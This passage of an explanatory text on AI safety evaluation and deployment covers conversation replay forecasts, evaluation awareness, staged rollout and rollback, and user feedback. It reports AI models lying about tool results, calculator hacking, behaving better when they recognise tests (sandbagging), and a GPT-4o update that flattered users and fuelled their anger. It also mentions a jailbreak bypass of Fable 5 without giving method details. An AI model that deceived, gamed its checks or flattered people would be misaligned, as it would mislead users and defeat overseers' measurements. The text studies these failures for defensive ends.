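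Even a typing error can look like a change in a model's behavior. The same researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 answers, when it was 267.7. Measured against the wrong figure, GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 would have seemed more than four times as high, when it was only about a fifth higher.

### Replaying real conversations

Prompts in fixed or fresh sets may not resemble real use, even with careful grading. OpenAI's deployment simulation, the replay method described earlier, avoids much of this problem by having the new model answer messages picked at random from recent conversations. Williams and colleagues added three steps in their June 2026 study of the method.

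1. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
2. **Forecast.** Graders with fixed instructions count each listed kind of misbehaviour. The researchers record these rates as forecasts and freeze them.
3. **Check.** After release, the same graders measure real conversations with the new model.

Most safety tests don't produce a prediction that can be checked after release. A report that a model failed 3% of a hard test set, for example, doesn't predict how often the model will fail in use. If the developer also forecasts 20 failures per 100,000 answers after release, they can find out within weeks whether the forecast was wrong.

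The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Its 20 categories were 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment and help with violence, and nine kinds of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, but for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 they reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

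Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the set of challenging prompts that OpenAI was already using for launch decisions was right in seven. Across all categories, including misalignment, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

Three of the rival method's six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose or fell several-fold. This illustrates how a test set becomes less useful once models pass every prompt. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts. Replay got all four right, but that is a small sample.

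The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
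| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools was about to triple, and replay predicted both the increase and its size. A developer with that forecast could have delayed the release or worked on the problem first.

In the worst result, shown in the last row, replay predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by about half, but they rose. Anyone relying on these two forecasts would have wrongly concluded that both behaviours were improving.

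Nor did replay beat the laziest possible forecast, which is that every rate will stay as it was. Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance. They scored each forecast p against the K cases found in N answers:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. Replay had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate this average, so a single category can change which method has the better average. Replay would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and a much worse one than the other method if lying about tools were excluded.

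Replay beat a forecast of no change mostly in categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer to the real rate in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer does not know before release which categories will change that much.

Across three releases and 20 categories, the study's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This figure needs the same caution, because the rates differ so much between categories. In the GPT-5.4 data alone, they run from about two to more than 300 per 100,000, so a method can get a high correlation just by predicting that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates do almost as well, at about 0.87.

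Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first forecasts were not significantly better than those from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The second forecasts were significantly better (p = 0.006), but the team then found a mistake that had put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, which the team does not treat as confirmatory. Together, the three results make the claim of superiority look modest, and the team deserves credit for publishing all of them.

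The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, a check that would be useful to any team that adopts the method. In a perfect simulation, the rates would match those in real use, so any gap beyond sampling noise comes from the test setup. The researchers used this check to trace most of their largest errors to the replay environment. They suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

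### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations because agents' actions have side effects. An unreleased model cannot safely repeat a session in which its predecessor edited files and sent network requests, but taking away all its tools would make the test unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the programming agent Codex. This model could see what the tools had returned in the original session and had a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also search a database of past tool responses and had read-only access to network services.

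To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the imitator over eight rounds against this type of judge, and GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge. A stronger judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 could not.

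Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 internally, this method predicted that the model would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Such forecasts matter because an agent can do damage before any customer has access to it, as OpenAI's 2026 incidents showed.

### Models that recognise tests

The main objection to safety testing of any kind is that the model may know it is a test. Evaluation awareness can distort a comparison over time even if the prompts and the grader never change. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is:

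(1 − a) × 2%

Suppose two versions of a model both behave unsafely in 2% of cases, except in tests they recognise, where they always behave safely. The older version recognises half the tests, so its measured rate of unsafe behaviour is 1%. The newer version recognises 95% of them, so its measured rate is 0.1%. The developer would see a tenfold improvement even though the model is no safer for users.

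The study measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. The researchers gave a fresh copy of the model a transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, more broadly, for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming. Scheming tests check whether a model will deceive or sabotage, and reward hacking tests check whether it will cheat to get a good score.

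| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

In each of the six groups of traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations contain similar clues, which helps explain the 5% false-positive rate. Many of the false positives came from users trying out the model's abilities or doing homework.

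A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 could identify practically every transcript as a test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of them. It may usually not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have done so without writing it down. Only the first explanation would be reassuring, and these data cannot distinguish between the two.

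They also do not show how much awareness changed what the model did. Another model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about oversight influenced the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings suggest a large effect, but they are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A direct test would be to remove the clues from the same scenarios and check whether the behaviour changed.

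OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats sandbagging, where a model performs differently in evaluations than under real conditions, as an area for research. If a model sandbags, OpenAI would either find a test that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee meeting its recommended safety standard, partly because models may detect and manipulate tests.

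Replay is the best method so far, but it may become less reliable as models improve. A replayed conversation contains an older model's answers, and a more capable model might notice that they are not in its own style. Developers should therefore repeat the awareness measurements with each new model before trusting the comparison.

Grading replays also depends on honest reasoning, because graders often need a model's reasoning to tell deliberate deception from a mistake. If future models reason less openly, the measured rate of deception could fall simply because graders lack the evidence to identify it.

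### What replay cannot test

Replaying conversations is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. OpenAI therefore still considers adversarial evaluation, red-teaming and targeted tests for rare harms necessary.

Replay also makes it hard to detect harm that builds up over a long conversation through the new model's own habits, because the new model writes only the final answer. In a chat of 20 exchanges, the old model wrote the first 19 answers. This might be why replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence in 10.6 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 32.1, though errors in the replay environment could also explain the difference. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

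Outside evaluators also have no recent private conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% by guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to check whether a developer's claims are roughly plausible, but not to detect a moderate decline.

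New abilities are the hardest to test. If a developer gives a chatbot access to users' bank accounts, no earlier conversation will contain a request to move money, because users knew the chatbot could not do it. The developer can invent such requests, but these can be recognisable as tests and unrepresentative of real use. Realistic requests will exist only after some users have the feature.

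## Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to successively larger groups of users, or adds abilities in stages, and checks the results at each step. Giving a new feature to a few users first lets the developer see realistic requests while limiting the risk. If a check goes badly, the developer can pause the release or roll it back by returning users to an earlier version.

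### Six forms of gradual release

"Staged release" can refer to several practices, which produce different kinds of evidence.

| Form | Who gets the new version | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow testing | Nobody: it processes copies of live requests, and users see only the old version's answers | Crashes, costs and differences between the two versions' answers | How people react to the new answers |
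| Canary group | A small share of traffic | Failures bad enough to stop the release | Rare failures |
| A/B test | A randomly chosen group, often as large as the group that keeps the old version | Which version does better on the chosen metrics | Harm outside those metrics |
| Opt-in trial | Volunteers | Problems that keen users run into | Problems of less experienced users |
| Vetted access | People or organisations that the developer has checked | What experts can do with the system | Misuse by strangers |
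| Withheld abilities | Everyone, but with some tasks blocked | How the rest of the system performs at full scale | Failures in the blocked tasks |

Shadow testing works best for components that don't affect what happens next. Anthropic tested its weapons classifier this way, running it on production traffic without letting it block anything. The method is less suitable for a chatbot, because the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer. With an agent, the team also has to simulate the new version's actions, or both versions could, for example, issue the same refund.

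Canary groups are named after the birds that warned miners of gas. A canary group and an A/B test can split traffic the same way, but a team uses a canary group to decide whether to stop the rollout and an A/B test to decide which version to keep.

Staging abilities lets everyone have the system from the start. The retailer could let its agent refund up to $20 in the first month and up to $100 after that. The Frontier Model Forum lists similar limits for AI agents, such as requiring human approval before they run code and capping how long they work alone.

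### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI popularised the term in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May it also released sample outputs from all four versions, so that researchers could train people and classifiers to recognise machine-written text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but only the smaller versions had been public until then. It could not reverse any of the four releases, because anyone could keep a copy of the weights.

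Most later frontier models ran on their developers' own servers. Staging came to mean limiting who could use a model or what they could do with it, and developers could withdraw access if something went wrong.

In 2026 Anthropic staged the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic was worried about the model, so it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its own staff use an early version widely. It then gave the model to outside partners who maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.

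| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Reason or evidence that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | It passed the 24-hour review |
| Early April | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview | Its hacking skills could help attackers if it were widely available |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations become eligible | Several weeks of work with the first partners, who had found over 10,000 serious flaws |
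| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and existing partners get Mythos 5 | New safeguards withstood extensive attacks by testers |
| 12 June | Everyone loses both models | A US government order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | The company had worked with the government on the reported weakness |
| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 | The government lifted its order, and a new classifier blocked the reported technique |

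The evidence for general release came mostly from tests of the safeguards. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. When an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

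The partners' months with Mythos Preview could add little to this evidence. The partners were vetted defenders who needed the hacking skills that Fable 5 blocks, so they had little reason to attack the safeguards. This stage of the rollout gave them time to repair software and showed what the model could do, but it was a poor test of a release to unvetted users.

OpenAI took a similar step on 26 June, when *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the US government's request, the company would first offer its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. Customers needed government clearance, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of normal work. Trusted partners are well placed to show whether the safeguards disrupt normal work, but finding out whether they stop misuse depends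 more on red-teaming.

By November, Anthropic was routinely separating public access from vetted access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a generally available model that passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Vetted organisations can apply to use a less restricted version of the same model, called Claude Mythos 5.2.

### The four premises

The case for staging rests on four premises about the failure that a developer hopes to catch.

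1. It appears in a small group of users.
2. It appears soon, before the next stage.
3. It shows in the metrics that the developer has chosen.
4. The developer can reverse it.

The first three premises held for the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. A new file made its software on Windows computers check a 21st value when the software supplied only 20, so it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. A canary group of a thousand machines would have revealed the fault within minutes, because the computers crashed almost as soon as they received the file.

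CrowdStrike staged releases of the program itself, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the frequent small files that describe new kinds of attack to everyone at once, because speed matters when attackers are already active. The company later started staging these files too. AI developers can make the same mistake by not staging changes to system prompts and default settings, which look minor compared with a new model.

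CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those that had received it crashed before they could download a repair, so someone had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

Fable 5 is a counterexample to the first premise. The US government ordered its suspension three days after launch because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor, since several less capable models could find the same flaws. Either way, the Mythos partners could not have been expected to find the weakness, because they were using a version with different safeguards.

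The second premise failed when Waymo extended its driverless taxi service to freeways. It began offering these rides to customers in November 2025. The first incident in its recall report occurred five months later, on 11 April 2026, when a car drove into a freeway construction zone. A canary period of a week or a month would probably have found no problem.

The third premise depends on what the developer measures. A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did well in its A/B test but made the model flatter users. Waymo's recall report mentions no collisions in construction zones, so a team that counted crashes but not entries into closed lanes would have seen nothing wrong.

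Releasing to fewer users first protects the rest from failures, but it also limits what the team can learn. A failure that would occur ten times a day after a full release would occur only once every ten days in a canary group with 1% of the traffic, so the team would have very little chance to notice it.

### How large a canary group has to be

The sample size depends on the change that the team wants to detect. Let p₁ be the old version's failure rate and p₂ the rate that would worry the team. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real), each group needs about:

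n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution. The first sets the false alarm rate and the second sets the power. The last column below assumes a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1% go to the canary group and another 1% serve as the comparison.

| Change in the failure rate | Conversations needed in each group | Time needed |
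|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 1.5% | About 7,700 | Under 2 hours |
| From 1 to 2 in 100,000 | About 2.4 million | About 24 days |

Detecting the second change takes about 300 times as many conversations as detecting the first, even though the second is a doubling and the first is only a 50% increase. By the end of the 24 days, the canary group would have had about 47 failures, compared with 24 in the other group.

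A team can save some time by comparing the canary group with everyone else. If the canary group has 1% of the traffic and the old version has 99%, the canary group needs about 4,700 conversations for the first change and 1.6 million for the second. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, so the team needs more conversations if it assigns whole users to the groups and some users have many failures each.

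Small companies can't reach these numbers. The retailer's agent issues 2,000 refunds a week, so if the retailer split them equally between two versions, it would need nearly eight weeks to detect a rise in improper refunds from 1% to 1.5%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 280 refunds per group. The retailer can therefore use a canary group to catch a badly broken update, but it has to look for smaller faults in other ways, such as replaying old refund requests.

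The fastest result in the table is a little misleading because two hours of traffic on a Tuesday afternoon include no weekend users and few from countries where it is night. A team should usually run the canary group for at least a week, even if it collects enough conversations sooner.

### Stopping early

If the new version is obviously broken, a team will want to find out before it has collected 7,700 conversations. But checking the results five times along the way, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms each time, gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential testing reduces that risk by making each check stricter.

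In a design Stuart Pocock published in 1977, a team that plans five equally spaced checks stops if the p-value falls below about 1.6% at any of them. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. To keep 80% power for detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, the team must allow for up to 9,500 conversations per group instead of 7,700, but it can stop much sooner if the damage is large. If the failure rate has jumped to 3%, the first check, after about 1,900 conversations per group, will catch it about 98% of the time. The e-values described earlier allow a check after every conversation.

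Early stopping makes more sense for reversing a release than for widening it. A bad early result is a reason to protect users at once, but a good one might only mean that a slow failure has not had time to appear. One Claude Code bug, for example, affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

### Why volunteers can mislead

Volunteers often know more about the technology than other users and may be more patient with its faults. Suppose a new version fails in 0.2% of conversations with experienced users and 2% of those with beginners. If 90% of volunteers are experienced but only 20% of all users are, the trial will show a failure rate of 0.38%, but the full release will fail in 1.64% of conversations, more than four times as often.

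If the team randomly gives half the volunteers the old version, it can compare the two versions fairly, but the results apply only to people like the volunteers. To learn about beginners, the team has to recruit some or weight the results by experience, as in stratified sampling.

The skill of early users matters more when users can influence the failure. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo first offered freeway rides to customers who had chosen a "freeway" preference in its app. Those passengers did not drive, so their skill could hardly have hidden a problem with construction zones. Chatbot users write half the conversation, so skilled early users could hide a problem that others would run into.

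### Criteria for widening, pausing and reversing

A team should decide which results will lead to each step before it sees any, because people who have worked on a release for months are likely to find reasons to dismiss a bad result. The criteria below are for a hypothetical chatbot whose answers are wrong 2% of the time.

| Decision | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Widen from 1% to 10% of traffic | Seven full days have passed, and the data rule out a rise in wrong answers of more than 0.2 percentage points |
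| Pause at the current stage | A metric crosses its sequential limit, or the monitoring data stop arriving |
| Reverse | Staff confirm one case of serious harm caused by the new version, or wrong answers rise by more than a full point |

The first row requires more than "no significant difference". Suppose a canary group and its comparison group each have 10 failures in 1,000 conversations. The data are still compatible with a rise of almost 0.9 percentage points, which would nearly double the failure rate. With a small enough sample, almost any version would pass a test that requires only "no significant difference".

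The frontier releases of 2026 had much vaguer criteria. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone eventually, provided it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, says the company had not yet developed them. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Both statements can be true if the last tests finished that week, but outsiders had no stated threshold to check them against. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public release came less than three months after the company had judged existing safeguards insufficient.

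The criteria for reversal were no clearer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern. The company objected that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but no developer claims its model resists every jailbreak.

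Anthropic has since proposed to score each jailbreak on four points, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

On this scale, a trick that makes a model find flaws would score low on the first point if weaker models also find those flaws. The draft still needs thresholds for which scores justify a pause. It would also help if someone other than the developer assigned the scores.

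### How Waymo withdrew one stage

A developer that rolls out abilities separately can withdraw one and leave the rest in place. Waymo, for example, restricted or stopped freeway driving three times in 2026. Its report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes how the problem developed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

In six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. City rides continued, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after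 safety and software concerns* reports.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. But in November, after further incidents, California's motor vehicle department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that these recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

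The withdrawals worked well to limit harm. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most of the service was unaffected. Being able to pause with little disruption probably also made the decision easier.

The decisions to reopen worked less well. The April measures dealt with planned closures and missing ramp signs, but the next failure involved cones. The June software was meant to improve recognition of construction zones in general, but cars still entered them. It would have been better to reopen only after the cars had driven safely past enough construction zones, perhaps with a safety driver on board. By the rule of three, it takes 30,000 encounters without a mistake to show that a car enters a closed lane less than once in 10,000.

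Waymo has also withdrawn narrower parts of its service. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, it stopped operating in more of the conditions where flooding was likely while it worked on a permanent fix for cars that might encounter flooded, higher-speed roads. An AI company could similarly stop an agent from making payments but leave its search tool on.

### Why rollback is harder than it sounds

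Switching back to the old model may take minutes, but it does not reverse the changes made since the new version was released. Customers may have rewritten their prompts and software to suit the new version, so that the old one now gives them worse results than before. The supplier may also have reassigned the servers that ran the old version.

Data stored by the new version can also cause harm after a rollback. Suppose a chatbot has a memory, and its new version wrongly records that a user has no allergies. After the rollback, the old version reads that note and gives dangerous advice, although its weights and prompts are fine. The team has to find and correct everything the new version wrote, which is much easier if each record shows which version wrote it.

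Some actions cannot be undone. If the retailer's agent wrongly issues 500 refunds of $40, a rollback prevents further refunds but does not recover the $20,000. The retailer could ask customers to return the money, but an agent that has emailed private files to strangers can't retrieve them. Delaying such actions helps because if the retailer holds refunds for an hour before sending them to the bank, the team can cancel the last hour's worth.

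A rollback can also be broader than anyone intended. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. To withdraw a system from only one group, developers need a way to identify that group beforehand.

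Returning to the old version may be dangerous, for example if the new one fixed a serious security flaw. In that case, disabling a single feature or adding a filter is safer. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5, adding a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to stage any rollout before publication, for instance by offering the model through its own servers for a few months.

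A rollback is worth practising. A team can return the canary group to the old version, time the switch, and check that the old version can still read the data.

### Is staging worth the delay?

In 2024 a contributor to an AI safety forum argued that staged release might matter less than its popularity suggested. New models rarely advanced the frontier by much, the contributor wrote, so there was little need for smaller steps. Staging would also add almost nothing if a developer tested well before release, left a safety margin, guarded against jailbreaks and monitored for misuse. The contributor acknowledged that no developer did all of this well, and expected staging to become more important once a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. They tentatively proposed releasing frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding.

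One respondent argued that developers cannot easily withhold scaffolding because customers usually build it themselves. Others answered that a developer could keep its own best scaffolding private, or offer only a managed interface with rate limits and monitoring. Another respondent agreed that small advances need no staging, but only if the model has no weaknesses that slightly broader testing would expose, and added that publishing a model's weights makes a staged release impossible.

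The first premise of the sceptical argument no longer holds as of 2026. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a larger jump in abilities than most of its earlier releases, and the jump came in hacking, where misuse can do great damage. The sceptic expected staging to matter in this situation.

The second premise, that good testing and safeguards make staging unnecessary, looks weaker too. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet a bypass was found within days. Anthropic also says it found problems in its safety processes after staff had used Mythos Preview internally, so it learned something from an early stage that its tests had not shown. However, the bypass appears to have done little harm, which supports the sceptic's view that strong safeguards provide most of the protection.

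Delaying a release can cause harm that a safety case can easily leave out. If a new version halves the rate of a harmful failure from 2 to 1 in 100,000 conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a day has about 100 extra failures for every day it keeps most users on the old version, or about 2,400 over a 24-day wait for the canary result. Urgent safety fixes therefore need a faster schedule, though CrowdStrike's experience suggests that even an hour with a small group is much better than releasing to everyone at once.

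Vetted access also leaves companies without it to defend themselves with weaker tools than their vetted competitors have. OpenAI complied with the government's request but objected that such limits keep the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and should not become the norm. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need advanced tools for cyber defence, but its programme had reached about 200 by June.

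The partners gain a head start that lasts only until other developers catch up. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. On 26 June, less than three months after the first partners gained access, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while writing about a third as much text. Defenders need the head start to verify, report and repair flaws, which Anthropic says is now slower than finding them.

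## User feedback and incident reports

A staged rollout stops a bad release only if somebody notices the problem. When a failure doesn't change the metrics, users are often the ones who notice it, as in both Claude episodes. Developers learn of such failures through five channels.

| Channel | Example | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A thumbs-down on one answer | Common faults that users can see | Errors that users don't recognise, and harm that they enjoy |
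| Written complaints | An email about forgotten instructions | New kinds of failure | Problems of people who give up silently |
| Behavioural signals | Asking the same question again | Frustration among people who never fill in forms | The cause of the frustration |
| Outside researchers' reports | A jailbreak with steps to repeat it | Weaknesses that take skill to trigger | How often ordinary users meet the problem |
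| Formal incident reports | A company's notice to a regulator | Serious harm, and patterns across companies | Anything outside the legal definition |

Ratings are quick to give but come without an explanation. A thumbs-down on an answer about refunds may mean that the answer was wrong, or only that the customer dislikes the refund policy. Written complaints take longer to read, but they can describe failures that nobody had thought to measure. For example, if a customer writes that the assistant forgot everything over lunch, engineers can test whether it keeps the context of a conversation after a break of similar length.

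Behavioural signals include retries, abandoned conversations and irritated replies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used a language model to classify the mood of messages that 372 Google developers sent to a programming assistant over nine weeks. It rated about 7% as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample, its labels matched those of human raters 75% of the time overall and 85% for negative messages. The model had at first wrongly labelled many pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers added a step to remove them.

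This method works only from a developer's second message onward, because the first comes before any answer. A third of the conversations had only one message and so gave no signal. Some of those developers probably got what they needed, while others may have read a useless answer and left, but the logs look the same in both cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice.

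OpenAI trains the model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

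In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, with ratings making up the rest, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, and training then favours flattery even though nobody decided to reward it.

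In OpenAI's review before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh the testers' concerns against good test results, and it released the update on the basis of those results.

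The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that users can like a harmful change, so their approval does not measure safety. Someone who writes an angry message about a relative and gets enthusiastic agreement may well click thumbs-up, but the harm comes later and may fall on the relative. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update. The test was also not an independent check, because its metrics included the same kind of ratings that training had rewarded.

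Disapproval is better evidence than approval. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem. A fall in ratings is therefore a good reason to investigate, but safety tests are still needed when ratings rise.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used behavioural signals from real conversations to improve a chatbot. Human judges preferred the results for some signals, including one that rewarded longer replies or conversations. But the version rewarded for getting replies from users produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people tend to reply to provocation.

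OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and by treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some launches. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure. The rule about blocking launches covers more problems but is harder to apply, because testers will feel uneasy about many harmless updates. The team could settle such doubts with quick tests, for example by giving the old and new versions the same 200 bad business plans and counting how often each praises them.

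The company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

### Few people respond, and they differ from the rest

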